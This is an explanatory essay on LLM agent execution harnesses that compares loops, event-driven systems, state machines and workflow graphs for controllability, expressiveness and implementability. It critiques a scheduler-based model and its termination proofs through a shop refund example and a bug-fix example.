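# Controllability, expressiveness and implementability in LLM agent execution systems

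## What an execution system does, and the three goals

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that lets it act, such as by querying a database, editing a file or sending a payment. This software, which engineers call an execution system or a harness, decides which step runs next, runs it, handles failures and keeps records. It also provides memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools for acting on an environment, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists as the minimum a bare model lacks.

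The word "harness" has more than one meaning. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses it for the whole external system around a model, including the rules for what the model sees and when a run may stop. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, reserves it for systems in which the next step depends on the last observation, and calls a fixed sequence of steps an orchestrator. The broader sense is better for comparing designs, because some of them are fixed sequences. Many developers start from a framework, which Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, define as reusable software for developing and running agents.

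Builders want an execution system to be controllable, expressive and implementable. Roughly, this means that people can tell what it will do and what it did, that it can handle many kinds of task, and that it is not too hard to build. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) argues that these goals compete. How much they compete depends on the design.

### The agent loop

A call to a model starts with a prompt, which contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

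*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles the model's replies. Each reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The execution system, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

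```
context = instructions + tool list + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output to the user
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    context = context + output + result
```

This loop goes back to *ReAct* (2022) by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. The model picks action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which contains every observation and action so far. *ReAct* also lets the model write "thoughts", which change nothing in the outside world but stay in the context and inform later actions.

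Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a €180 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, contact staff, issue refunds and send email. Under shop policy, a member of staff must approve any refund above €100.

In a loop, the model looks up the order, then looks up the policy and finds that the refund needs approval. It contacts a member of staff, issues the refund, emails the customer and stops. On another run with the same message, it may read the policy first or never read it. Nothing in the seven lines above makes the refund wait for approval. The rule exists only as text in the context, unless someone builds it into the refund tool.

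The loop also has only one exit, which the model's output controls. Yao and colleagues found that their 2022 model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They cut runs off after seven steps on a question-answering test and five on a fact-checking test. Such caps remain common, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*.

### Four other designs

An event-driven system passes work along through events, which are small typed records of something that has happened. In LlamaIndex's *Agent Workflows*, a step receives an event, does some work and returns another event, which triggers whichever step accepts that type. The customer's message becomes a "refund requested" event. The lookup step turns it into "order found", and the eligibility step turns that into "refund allowed" or "approval needed". Events from outside the system can also start whole tasks. *Autonomous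 Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a task manager built at the software company SAP, in which a model decides whether an incoming event opens a new task or belongs to an existing one. A second email about the coffee machine could then join the open case instead of starting a second refund.

A state machine keeps each case in one of a finite list of states and defines the permitted moves between them. The refund might be in "checking", "awaiting approval", "refunding" or "closed". *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the rule for moving as a function δ: S × Γ* → S, which takes the current state and the message history and returns the next state. The function can search for text, such as "Error" in a tool's output, or query a model. The design usually includes an error state for handling failures,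 and a counter ends any run that makes too many moves. The formal definition in *SHERPA* (2025) adds guards, which are conditions that must hold before a move can happen. A guard on the move into "refunding" could require a staff signature.

A workflow graph represents steps as nodes and the permitted transitions or dependencies between them as edges. Looking up the order and reading the policy do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. The decision starts after both finish. One branch then goes through approval and the other goes straight to the refund, and the email comes last. Choosing a branch is called routing. LangChain's *Graph API* documents LangGraph, a widely used library for building such graphs. Some LangGraph edges always lead to the same node, while others call a function that picks the next node or nodes and may consult a model to do so. LangGraph permits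 cycles and by default stops a run that exceeds 25 rounds of execution. A workflow graph with no cycles is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, and no step in it can depend on itself, even indirectly.

Hybrids mix these patterns. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report a shift towards systems in which developers write the transitions and guardrails and models make local decisions. For the shop, this could mean a fixed graph in which one node, "investigate the complaint", contains a small loop. The SAP system is a different kind of hybrid, in which a model writes a DAG for the task and software checks it for cycles and references to missing nodes. An executor then runs every node whose prerequisites have finished. After each result, a model chooses whether to continue, retry the step or stop to change the plan. If it stops, a replanner can edit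 the graph while keeping the finished work. For example, if the order record showed that an outside seller had shipped the coffee machine, the replanner could add a step to contact that seller.

These categories overlap. Two LangGraph nodes connected in a cycle form an agent loop, and the loop that Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested could make several tool calls at once. Each label refers to a system's main pattern. The agent loop is the most common pattern in Wei's survey of open-source projects.

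### Controllability has three parts

Wei breaks controllability into predictability, verifiability and auditability. Predictability is how well one can tell before a run which steps may happen, in what order and how many times. Verifiability is how well one can check a run's properties before it starts. Auditability is how well one can establish after a run what the system did, under which plan and why.

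Predictability in this sense applies to the steps, not their content. A graph may fix when a model inspects the customer's photo, but the model may still find a crack on Monday and none on Tuesday. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) similarly distinguishes workflows, which fix the number of model calls, from loops, in which the model determines it. That is partly why people choose loops. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. A cap of 20 iterations would assure the shop that the run will end, but it would not ensure that the approval comes before the refund.

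Verifiability requires something that a person or program can check before the run. LangChain's library inspects a graph's structure when the developer compiles it and catches faults such as orphaned nodes. LlamaIndex's library checks that every event has a step that produces it and a step that consumes it, though it has trouble with events that a step's code sends dynamically. These checks are modest, and a graph that pays the refund before asking for approval could pass both. But because the graph shows the order of the steps, the shop could add a check that rejects any path to the refund that bypasses approval. With a loop, only the prompt, tools and limits can be inspected before the run.

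A system can have any one of these properties without the others. *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes agents that emit structured statements of intent instead of changing a project directly. A deterministic program validates these statements and records events in an append-only log. In the larger of the paper's two trials, four agents running on different models worked through 50 tasks and produced 86 events. If the shop's loop kept a log like this, it would be auditable but not predictable, because an auditor could replay the refund step by step even though nobody could have listed the steps in advance. A fixed graph that keeps no records is predictable, but an auditor has nothing to replay. A state machine with cycles can be verifiable without being fully predictable. For example, the shop can prove that every route to "refunding" passes through "awaiting approval" and still not know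 how often a case will return to "checking".

Wei is more critical of loops, arguing that when a model revises its plan during a run, the new plan overwrites the old one in the context, and nobody can later reconstruct which plan each action followed. This seems too strong for loops in general. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each new prompt normally begins with the previous one unchanged, and the model has a dedicated tool for updating its plan, so a log of tool calls would capture the revisions made through it. The objection does hold where the context is the only record, because Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a size limit.

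Even a full log of a loop lists plans and actions in time order but doesn't link each action to a plan. A reader can easily establish what was done but must partly infer which plan it was done under. The reasons for an action are harder still to recover, and the reader has to rely on the model's own account of them. Codex's reasoning records, for example, contain a readable summary alongside encrypted content.

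### Implementability

Implementability is how little engineering work and risk it takes to build and maintain the system. The loop is easy to implement because its control logic fits in seven lines. Anthropic observes that agents are typically just models using tools in a loop and advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results.

Structure creates extra work for developers. Wu and colleagues note that finer-grained states may give better control over a process but make the state machine more complex to define. In LangGraph, a node that pauses for a human starts again from the beginning when the human answers. This repeats any side effects from before the pause, meaning changes outside the system such as payments or emails. If the shop puts the refund and a later request for confirmation in the same node, the refund may run twice and the customer may get €360.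 LangChain tells developers to make nodes safe to repeat, for instance with a unique key that lets the payment service recognise a duplicate.

A product needs more than a seven-line loop, however. Much of Bolin's account is about keeping Codex's growing prompt affordable and inside the context window. Because of an early bug, Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which kept it from reusing earlier computation and made calls more expensive. Side effects can also be a problem in loops, because a model that repeats a step may repeat a payment.

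### Two meanings of expressiveness

Wei introduces expressiveness as the range of task structures a system can represent, but elsewhere in the paper uses the term more narrowly, for the combinations of steps that can be ready to start at the same time. Wei rates the agent loop low in this narrower sense. Anthropic, however, recommends agents for tasks that need flexibility. The two assessments are compatible because "expressiveness" can refer to either ability.

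One is the ability to represent parallel and alternative branches. The shop may want to run the order lookup and the policy check in parallel, and to refund the card or, if it has expired, issue store credit. A DAG represents both arrangements explicitly, and the executor follows them on every run. A loop can produce the same behaviour, since many models can request several tools in one reply, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour because it doesn't represent the branches. As Wei points out, the model may request the tools together on one turn and one after the other on the next.

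The other is the ability to choose new steps in response to what the system finds. Suppose the order record shows that the courier delivered the coffee machine to a neighbour, who opened the box. A loop with an email tool can write to the courier, ask the customer for the neighbour's account and return to the refund later, even if nobody planned for this case. A fixed DAG has no node for the neighbour and can follow only the branches its author drew, such as "unclear case, pass to staff". It also can't keep asking the customer for a better photo until it gets one, because that would need a cycle.

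So a loop is weak on the first ability and strong on the second, and a fixed DAG is the reverse. A single rating for expressiveness hides this difference and can make either design look more capable.

Some designs lie in between. LangGraph lets a graph run one node many times in parallel, once for each item in a list whose length becomes known only during the run. If the customer complains about five items, LangGraph starts five copies of the damage check. Only the number of steps adapts, not their kind. The replanner of Dhanyamraju and colleagues also adds new kinds of steps, but it does so by changing the plan.

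### What a reviewer can approve

The distinction matters for oversight because a reviewer can approve in advance only what has already been specified. With the fixed graph, the shop's compliance officer can read the whole procedure once, see that no refund above €100 goes out without a signature, and approve thousands of cases together. That approval covers the order of the steps, but not the model's verdict on any particular photo.

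A loop has no procedure for the officer to read. The officer can instead approve the list of tools and set limits on them, or approve individual actions as the model proposes them. De Macedo's example of the second approach is the coding agent Cline, which gives up speed for safety by asking for human approval before each sensitive action. An officer who works this way sees one refund at a time and cannot see what the model will do next. For limits, de Macedo proposes a useful test: a control counts only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. A refund tool that rejects any sum above €100 without a signature passes this test, but a prompt asking the model to seek approval does not.

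A hybrid gives the officer a plan to read before anything happens, which a loop does not. The officer's approval lasts only until the replanner changes the graph. If the replanner adds a payment to the outside seller, the officer has not seen that step, so the shop must either stop the run and ask again or have decided beforehand what an added step may do.

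## Agents described as schedulers

A scheduler is a program that decides which piece of waiting work starts next. Operating systems use one to share a processor among programs, and workflow engines such as Apache Airflow use one to run data jobs in the right order. Wei treats every LLM execution system as a scheduler, including the agent loop. Loops and graphs can then be described in the same terms and compared mainly by which steps could start now and what picks among them.

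### The five parts

Wei writes an execution system as the tuple (S, U, P, O, Δ). The table shows what each symbol would mean for the shop's refund graph when a case opens.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund graph |
|---|---|---|
| S | The status of every step | "Look up order" and "read policy" are ready, and all other steps are pending |
| U | The ready set, or the steps that could start now | {look up order, read policy} |
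| P | The scheduling policy, which picks from the ready set | Start with "look up order" |
| O | The possible outcomes of a step: success, failure, retry or escalate | The lookup succeeds |
| Δ | The transition function, which updates the statuses after an outcome | Mark the lookup as executed and work out the ready set again |

The ready set is the core of the model. Let V be the set of steps, E the dependencies between them and s_v the status of step v. Then

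U(S) = { v ∈ V : s_v = ready, and s_u = executed for every (u, v) ∈ E }

A step belongs to the ready set if it is waiting to start and everything it depends on has finished successfully. Other designers use the same rule, including in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026).

The policy P: 2^V → V takes a set of steps and returns one of them. If P is a function, it always makes the same choice from the same ready set. Wei allows for choices by a model by letting P be a relation, so that the choice can differ between runs. As written, P starts one step at a time, although Wei's graph design starts every ready step at once. Letting P return a subset of the ready set would remove this mismatch and would also let a policy hold back a ready step, for instance when two steps would write to the same file.

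The transition function has the form Δ: S × V × O → S. It changes the statuses of steps but never adds a step to V. This form suits a fixed graph, whose steps all exist before the run, better than a loop, in which the model generates each step during the run.

### One ready step or several

Wei calls a system a single-ready-unit scheduler if |U(s)| ≤ 1 at every reachable state s, meaning that at most one step is ready at a time. It is a multi-ready-unit scheduler if |U(s)| > 1 in at least one reachable state. The label depends on the plan as well as the software. Wei accepts that a graph executor is a single-ready-unit scheduler when it is given a plain chain of steps, because two steps are never ready at once. Such cases may be common, since Wei roughly estimates that only 30–40% of agent tasks contain natural parallelism.

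When more steps are ready than the system can start at once, their order affects the total time, but only to a limited extent. Wei cites a 1969 result by Ronald Graham that a job on m identical machines takes at most 2 − 1/m times as long as it would under the best possible schedule, provided no machine is idle while a step is ready. With two machines, even a careless order takes at most 50% longer than the best schedule.

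Wei classifies the agent loop as a non-deterministic single-ready-unit scheduler. The ready set has one member because the model produces one action at a time, and the policy is not a function because the same context can produce a different action on another run. These two claims don't fit together well, since a policy with only one action to choose from can make only one choice, which is why Wei calls it "vacuous". The variation must come from whatever puts the action into the ready set.

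Because a loop records no dependencies, one could also treat every call its tools allow as ready at every turn, and the model as the policy that picks one. The shop's loop has five tools, so its ready set would always include "issue refund", even before anyone has approved the refund. On this reading, the loop has too many ready steps rather than too few, and it lacks a rule to remove the unsafe ones. This describes the shop's problem better than Wei's version does. It also puts the loop at the opposite end of the scale for ready-set size, so any conclusion that rests on that size depends on how the loop is modelled.

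Wei arranges systems along three axes: the size of the ready set, how explicit the policy is, and whether the policy is deterministic. The least explicit policies are a model's inference over its context, followed by prompts that constrain the model's output, and the most explicit are written rules over a formal state. Adding a written plan to a loop's prompt makes the policy more explicit but leaves the ready set at one.

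The axes are easy to mix up. Task-Decoupled Planning breaks a task into a DAG of sub-goals and works on them one at a time, so Wei classifies it as single-ready-unit. But under Wei's formula, two sub-goals that have all their prerequisites are both in the ready set, even if the system's policy is to start only one.

### Where parallel tool calls fall

According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a model may by default call several functions in one turn, but developers can turn this option off to limit it to at most one. Wei calls a system that uses this option a "parallel loop". Its ready set can contain more than one step, but the model decides which steps go into it. The claim that a loop never has two ready steps is therefore true only when parallel calls are off.

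Several tool calls in one reply don't necessarily run at the same time. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, which uses the same loop as the coding agent Claude Code, read-only tools can run concurrently, but tools that change something, such as file edits and shell commands, run one after another. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs all calls in sequence by default and labels the parallel option experimental. In both systems, the model generates a batch of calls and ordinary code controls how they run. So even a loop can contain a small amount of explicit, deterministic scheduling, which a single rating for its policy would not reflect.

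The feature described in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* is harder to classify. The model writes a short JavaScript program that calls tools and can contain parallel calls, loops and conditions. In OpenAI's example, the program requests a product's stock level and the demand for it at the same time, waits for both and computes the shortage. The code requires this parallelism, just as a graph would. The policy is also explicit, since anyone can read the program, and its control flow involves no further choices by the model. But the model writes the program during the run, and may write a different one next time.

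Wei's axes do not capture this difference, because they describe the policy's properties and not who wrote it or when. They also miss it for graphs, since the planner in Graph Harness, Wei's own design, may be an LLM that writes the graph shortly before the graph runs. The difference matters to the shop's compliance officer, whose one-off approval can cover a developer's graph but not a plan or program that a model writes anew for each case.

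### A bug fix, run both ways

Wei compares the two designs on an invented ten-step task in which the system fixes an authentication bug in a Python project and updates the project's documentation. The system searches for the authentication files and the utility files, reads one of each, and works out the cause of the bug. It then has two alternative patches, A and B, and only one needs to succeed. The tests depend on either patch, the documentation update depends only on the analysis, and a final report depends on both the tests and the documentation.

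The loop takes 11 turns, one after another. The graph starts ten steps in six rounds.

| Round | Ready set in the graph | Size | Turns the loop spends on this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search authentication files, search utility files | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Read authentication file, read utility file | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Analyse the cause | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Patch A, patch B, update documentation | 3 | 6, 8, 10 |
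| 5 | Run tests | 1 | 7, 9 |
| 6 | Write report | 1 | 11 |

Three rounds contain more than one step, though Wei's text counts four. Round 5 also needs an addition to the ready-set formula, which requires every prerequisite to have been executed. One patch is marked "skipped" at the end of the run, so the tests could never start. Wei later handles this by defining an all_of join, which waits for every prerequisite, and an any_of join, which waits for one.

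Much of the difference between 11 and six comes from how Wei sets up the two runs. In the loop, the model applies patch A and two tests still fail, so it takes two more turns to apply patch B and test again. In the graph, patch A fails with a temporary error before it is tested, patch B succeeds, and the tests pass the first time. The loop would have needed nine turns if its first patch had worked, and six if the model had also requested the two searches together, the two reads together, and the patch and documentation update together.

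Batching like this is common in current agent loops. In Anthropic's example of a similar job, the model fixes failing tests in auth.ts over four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. The rerun has to follow the edit, and it does because the SDK runs such tools in sequence.

The graph guarantees that the two searches are ready at the same time on every run, and that the analysis cannot start until both files have been read. This holds regardless of the order the model would have produced without the graph.

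The guarantee is useful only if the graph is right. Suppose patch A finishes first but is wrong, as it was in the loop. The any_of join is satisfied once a patch finishes, before the tests run, so the system skips patch B and runs the tests, which fail. "Skipped" is a final status in Wei's design, so patch B cannot run without a new plan, whereas the loop just tries it. A planner could avoid this problem by including the tests in each patch's output contract (the conditions its result must meet before the step counts as done), but the example has a separate step for them.

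In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) add "repair edges", which let a failure late in a graph send work back to a step that has already finished. They point out that Wei deliberately leaves these out, because Wei's proof that every run ends relies on finished steps staying finished.

The round count is also a poor measure of time. Wei expects running time to fall in proportion to the available parallelism, but a round lasts as long as its slowest step. If the test suite takes ten minutes and everything else takes seconds, running two searches together saves almost no time. The ready set doesn't require rounds, either. Once the authentication search finishes, the system could start reading that file while the other search continues. LangGraph, however, runs in rounds, which LangChain calls super-steps.

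### Two patches on the same files

Patch A changes the authentication module, and patch B tries a different fix for the same bug, so both could easily edit the same file. Wei's formula can't detect this because a dependency records only that one step needs another to finish first, and neither patch needs the other. Both therefore count as ready, even if running them together is unsafe.

If the patches run at the same time on one copy of the code, the later write may erase the earlier one, or the file may end up with parts of both. In the second case, the tests would check an unintended mixture. Even the run in Wei's example is doubtful, because patch A fails partway and Wei does not say whether it left any changes behind. If it did, the record would show that patch B succeeded and patch A was skipped, while the files would contain parts of both.

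Wei's own rules seem to forbid this. Steps with serious side effects, including writes, may not run speculatively in parallel, and a check before the run is supposed to reject plans that break this rule. Applying two patches when only one is needed is speculative in the ordinary sense. Wei also excludes what the paper calls competitive parallelism, and the paper's example, "trying two different fixes and stopping after one succeeds", fairly describes round 4.

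It is unclear what happens to the losing patch. Wei defines the any_of join so that a patch that is still running becomes "skipped" as soon as the other one succeeds, but Wei's table of permitted status changes has no move from "running" to "skipped". If the system stops the patch halfway, something has to undo its edits, but if it lets the patch finish, the patch may overwrite the winner.

Existing systems have more safeguards. Anthropic's SDK would run the two edits in sequence, and OpenHands warns that concurrent tools that share state can interfere with each other. LangGraph's protection is narrower. According to LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE*, it raises an error if parallel nodes write to the same entry in the graph's shared state and the developer has not defined how to merge the results. This covers the data LangGraph manages, but not files that two nodes edit on disk.

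The simplest fix is to apply patch B only if patch A fails. The graph would still take six rounds when the first patch works, and seven when it doesn't. If speed matters more, each patch can have its own copy of the project. The system would patch and test both copies in parallel, then merge the first one that passes. This takes 12 steps in seven rounds instead of 10 steps in six, but it makes the parallel run safe and ensures that the join selects a patch that passed its tests.

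### Expressiveness as a range of ready sets

Wei uses this framework to define expressiveness as the variety of ready sets that a system can produce. A system that never has two steps ready at once therefore has low expressiveness by definition, and Wei adds that it cannot represent concurrent, conditional or fallback execution.

The claim about concurrent execution follows, since two steps cannot run together if only one is ever ready. The claims about conditional execution and fallback do not follow, because both can happen one step at a time. Conditional execution means choosing what to do based on a result, and fallback means trying something else after a failure. The loop in Wei's own example falls back to patch B at turn 8, after the tests fail.

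Wei could answer that the loop performs a fallback without representing one, since no plan included "try B if A fails" before the run. This difference matters to anyone who wants to check the plan in advance, but it concerns how explicit the policy is, not how many steps are ready. For example, a state machine can have an explicit transition from "tests failed" to "apply patch B" while only ever being in one state.

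The definition also leaves out what loops do best, such as fixing a bug that takes repeated rounds of editing and testing. A DAG with m test steps covers at most m rounds, apart from any fixed allowance for retries, so for any such graph, some bug needs more rounds than it allows. A loop continues until the tests pass or it reaches a limit. Drawing every path a loop might take under such a limit is impractical. A loop with ten tools and 11 turns can call its tools in 10^11, or 100 billion, different sequences, before counting the different inputs the model might give them.

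The size of the ready set therefore measures parallel structure but not run-time adaptation. Wei's paper also describes expressiveness as "the range of task structures" a system can represent, and under that definition its low rating for loops is misleading. Wei recommends loops or changeable graphs for jobs whose structure nobody can write down in advance, such as "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken".

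The ratings don't follow the definition consistently, either. Wei says that event-driven systems and state machines, like loops, have at most one ready step. By the definition, all three should get the same rating, but Wei rates state machines medium and the other two low. Some other idea of expressiveness must be affecting the ratings, perhaps the ability to draw branches.

### Controllability as a functional policy

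Wei defines controllability as "the degree to which P is functional and S is explicit". This means a system is controllable to the extent that the same situation always leads to the same choice and the status of each step is recorded outside a model's context.

These properties are useful but fall short of the predictability, verifiability and auditability that Wei wants the word to cover. A graph with both can still issue the refund before asking for approval, or delete its statuses at the end and leave an auditor nothing to check. A functional policy also doesn't fully determine what will happen, because the ready set depends on outcomes. In the bug-fix graph, the same rule starts the tests after patch A on one run and after patch B on another, depending on which finishes first.

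The ratings are again difficult to match to the definition. Wei rates state machines high and graph systems low, the same as agent loops, even though Wei's own mapping gives graph systems an explicit policy and state machines only a "semi-explicit" one.

The most charitable explanation is that Wei is thinking of how people use graph systems, particularly LangGraph. LangGraph lets a model choose between branches, so Wei describes its policy as semi-deterministic. Wei also says that a LangGraph program can add nodes and edges while it runs. With both kinds of change, a reviewer could rely on the graph much less than its diagram suggests.

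The point about routing is correct, and it applies to more than edges that consult a model. A node can also name its successor directly through a feature called Command. The arrows on the diagram then depend on a type annotation that the developer supplies, so the diagram may be incomplete or wrong if the annotation is missing or wrong. Cycles add to the uncertainty. Since version 1.0.6, the default limit on a run has been at least 10,000 rounds, which does little to contain a graph that keeps looping.

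The point about changing graphs is weaker for LangGraph, because LangChain describes a graph's topology as fixed when developers build it. The exception is a paused run, which resumes with whatever graph is compiled at that time. Developers may have added nodes or changed edges during the pause. For example, if a run pauses until the shop's staff approve a refund, an employee could approve it under one graph and the system could carry it out under another.

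Other systems change their graphs during a run. AgentKit's *Dynamic Components* describes a library in which code can add or remove nodes after a model answers a question, so that a "yes" and a "no" lead to different steps. The library rejects changes to nodes that have already run and undoes other changes at the end of each pass through the graph. The harness in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* also has a revisable graph, and checks it before execution for cycles, missing dependencies, excessive size and disallowed tools. A changeable graph can therefore still have firm limits, although nobody can approve all of its steps at the start.

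This explanation shows why a graph isn't automatically controllable, but it doesn't justify the ratings. A model that chooses among three branches has far less freedom than one that can call any tool at any time, so graphs with model-driven routing should still rank above loops. State machines can also use models for routing, and StateFlow's transition function may query one, yet Wei rates state machines high as a group. Parallelism can't explain the low rating either, because Graph Harness also runs steps in parallel and Wei presents it as highly controllable.

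The ratings more likely describe how the surveyed projects behaved, including how often they got stuck retrying after a failure. If so, they are an empirical claim about a small number of graph projects, and the scheduler model neither predicts it nor rules it out.

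## What a fixed plan guarantees and what it gives up

Wei's own design, Graph Harness, is meant to keep the parallel branches of a graph while making the system highly controllable. A planner writes a workflow graph before the run, software checks it, and its steps and dependencies are then fixed for the run. Wei presents the design through definitions and proofs but has not implemented it, so its guarantees depend entirely on the arguments for them.

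The design rests on four principles, and Wei says what each one costs.

| Principle | What Wei gives up | What Wei hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability first | Competitive parallelism, recursive expansion, rollback | Runs that people can predict and check |
| Stable commitment | Changes to the plan during a run | A record that ties every action to a plan |
| Bounded recovery | Letting a model improvise after a failure | No endless retrying |
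| Side-effect classification | Starting every ready step at once | No risky action on speculation |

Competitive parallelism means starting several approaches to the same problem and keeping the first that works. With recursive expansion, a step can become its own graph during the run, so that "investigate the complaint" might become five inquiries. With rollback, a failure can reopen a step that has already finished. Wei excludes all three because they make it harder to predict which steps will become ready.

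Wei intends the design for "verifiable engineering tasks", where someone can write down the dependencies before the run and check the results.

### How a run works

A plan consists of an identifier, a version number, the steps, their dependencies, a configuration for each step and an output contract. The configuration specifies the step's action, its retry policy and how serious its side effects are. The steps and dependencies don't change while the version is in force. Every status change in the log includes the version number, so an auditor can see which plan each action followed.

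The system has three layers. The planner, which may be a model, a template or a mix of the two, turns a request into a plan. The runtime carries out the plan and reports failures but does not decide what to do about them. The recovery layer diagnoses each failure, by fixed rules or with a model's help, and chooses the response.

Wei also separates the information that each layer can read. Steps can read an execution context, which holds their inputs, earlier results and the remaining budget. Only the planner and the recovery layer can read the diagnostic context, which holds the failure history and old plan versions. This prevents old failures from influencing later steps in ways that nobody can trace. However, a retried step starts without any information about what went wrong. If a model drafts the customer's email without the order number and the draft fails its contract, the second attempt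 gets the same prompt as the first. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, by contrast, a worker whose output fails a check gets the reason before it tries again.

Each step has one of ten statuses. It normally goes from pending to ready, then running, then executed if its result meets its output contract. A temporary fault, such as a lost connection, makes the step retryable and sends it back to pending. A step with serious side effects waits for a person's approval. Once a step is executed, failed, cancelled or skipped, no later event can change its status. As in the bug-fix example, an all_of join waits for every prerequisite, while an any_of join needs one success and skips the unfinished alternatives.

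After a failure, the recovery layer can take three actions, in a fixed order:

1. Retry the step as it is.
2. Patch the step, which changes its configuration but not the graph.
3. Replan, which replaces the whole version with a new one.

A counter on each step records how far recovery has gone, and the software rejects any request that skips a level. A model that mistakes a dropped connection for a flaw in the plan therefore can't discard the plan immediately. The fixed order can also waste effort, for example when the plan lacks a dependency and the system has to try a retry and a patch, neither of which will help, before it can replan.

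Patching a step's configuration fits poorly with the rest of the design. Wei requires a step to use up its retries before it can be patched, but a step with no retries left is marked as failed. That status is final, so the patched step could never run. An implementation would have to permit the patch earlier or add another status. A version fixes only the steps and their dependencies, so a patch could also change "issue refund" from a card payment to store credit without changing the version number. An auditor would notice the change only if the log of recovery actions, which Wei also asks for, included the full configuration.

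### Whether every run ends

Wei's termination theorem says that every step in a valid plan reaches a final status within a bounded time. Let τ_v be the timeout for step v, b_v the number of retries it may have, and H the longest that a step may wait for a person. The bound is

T ≤ Σ_v τ_v (b_v + 1) + Σ_(steps awaiting a person) H

The shop's refund plan might have these limits:

| Step | Timeout | Retries | Longest running time |
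|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 30 s | 2 | 90 s |
| Read policy | 30 s | 2 | 90 s |
| Decide on refund | 60 s | 1 | 120 s |
| Issue refund | 60 s | 0 | 60 s |
| Email customer | 30 s | 2 | 90 s |

The running times add up to 450 seconds, or 7.5 minutes. If staff have 24 hours to approve the refund, the run should end within 24 hours and 7.5 minutes. The formula treats the steps as if they ran one after another, but the two lookups can run together, so the steps need at most six minutes.

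Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this bound under Wei's assumption that finished steps stay finished. However, the proof has other problems.

The least serious problem is a miscount. Wei argues that a plan with |V| steps can go through at most |V| × 6 status changes, because six of the ten statuses are not final. This assumes that a step passes through each status only once. A step that succeeds immediately changes status three times, but each failed attempt adds four changes, since the step goes from pending to ready, running, retryable and back to pending. One retry therefore brings the total to seven. The correct limit is about 4(b_v + 1) per step. This is still finite, so the conclusion still holds. The time bound is unaffected because it does count retries.

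Approvals are a bigger problem because Wei's table of status changes doesn't record them. A running step whose side effects exceed a threshold has to wait for a person to approve it, and then returns to ready. When it runs again, its side effects still exceed the threshold, so it has to wait again. Staff could approve the €180 refund every day without the shop ever paying it, while the time bound allows for only one wait. To fix this, the system only has to store the approval with the step and check for it.

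The proof also omits what happens after a permanent failure. If the policy lookup fails permanently, the "decide" step can't become ready, because it needs both lookups to succeed. In Wei's table, a pending step can only become ready, so "decide" stays pending forever. This contradicts the theorem that every step reaches a final status. Cancelling everything that depends on a failed step would solve this.

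The most important gap is that the theorem covers only one plan version. A replan creates a new version with new steps and full retry budgets, and Wei sets no limit on the number of versions. If the payment service has suspended the shop's account, every version will fail within its time limit, and the planner can keep writing new ones. Wei criticises loops for the same endless recovery. A cap of R replans would limit the whole task's running time to R + 1 times that of the longest version, plus the time spent on diagnosis and planning, which Wei's formula leaves out.

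Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a similar result for their repair edges, which permit the rollback that Wei excludes and give reopened steps their attempts back. If step v may make m_v attempts in each pass and the run may have R repair rounds, the total is at most (R + 1) Σ m_v. The refund plan allows 12 attempts per pass, so two repair rounds would raise the limit to 36. The cap on repair rounds has to cover the whole run, because with a separate cap for each step, two steps could keep sending work back to each other without either one reaching its cap. Their software also reads the number of rounds from the log, because a counter in memory would return to zero after a crash. Rollback therefore multiplies the limit on attempts by a known factor, R + 1, and still allows a termination proof.

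A declared bound also needs code that enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their system checked elapsed time against the declared limit only between attempts, so a single attempt at a task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds. The missing enforcement had also hidden that most of the limits were too short. Of their 69 ready-made tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but a single turn by a real coding agent took a median of 48 seconds.

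### Finished and correct

A run can end with every step executed and still be wrong, because a check may accept a bad result. Wei's second theorem deals with this. If p_v is the probability that the check on step v is right when it accepts a result, and errors at different steps are independent, then

Pr(all results are correct) ≥ Π_v p_v

For ten steps at 0.99 each, the bound is about 0.90. At 0.95 each, it is about 0.60, so a ten-step plan whose checks are each 95% reliable may produce at least one wrong result in as many as two out of five runs.

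Independence is a strong assumption, particularly if one model wrote all the checks, but the theorem's guarantee is only a little weaker without it. The chance that at least one result is wrong can't exceed the sum of each result's chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten steps are right is therefore at least 0.90 if each step is right with probability 0.99, and at least 0.50 if that probability is 0.95.

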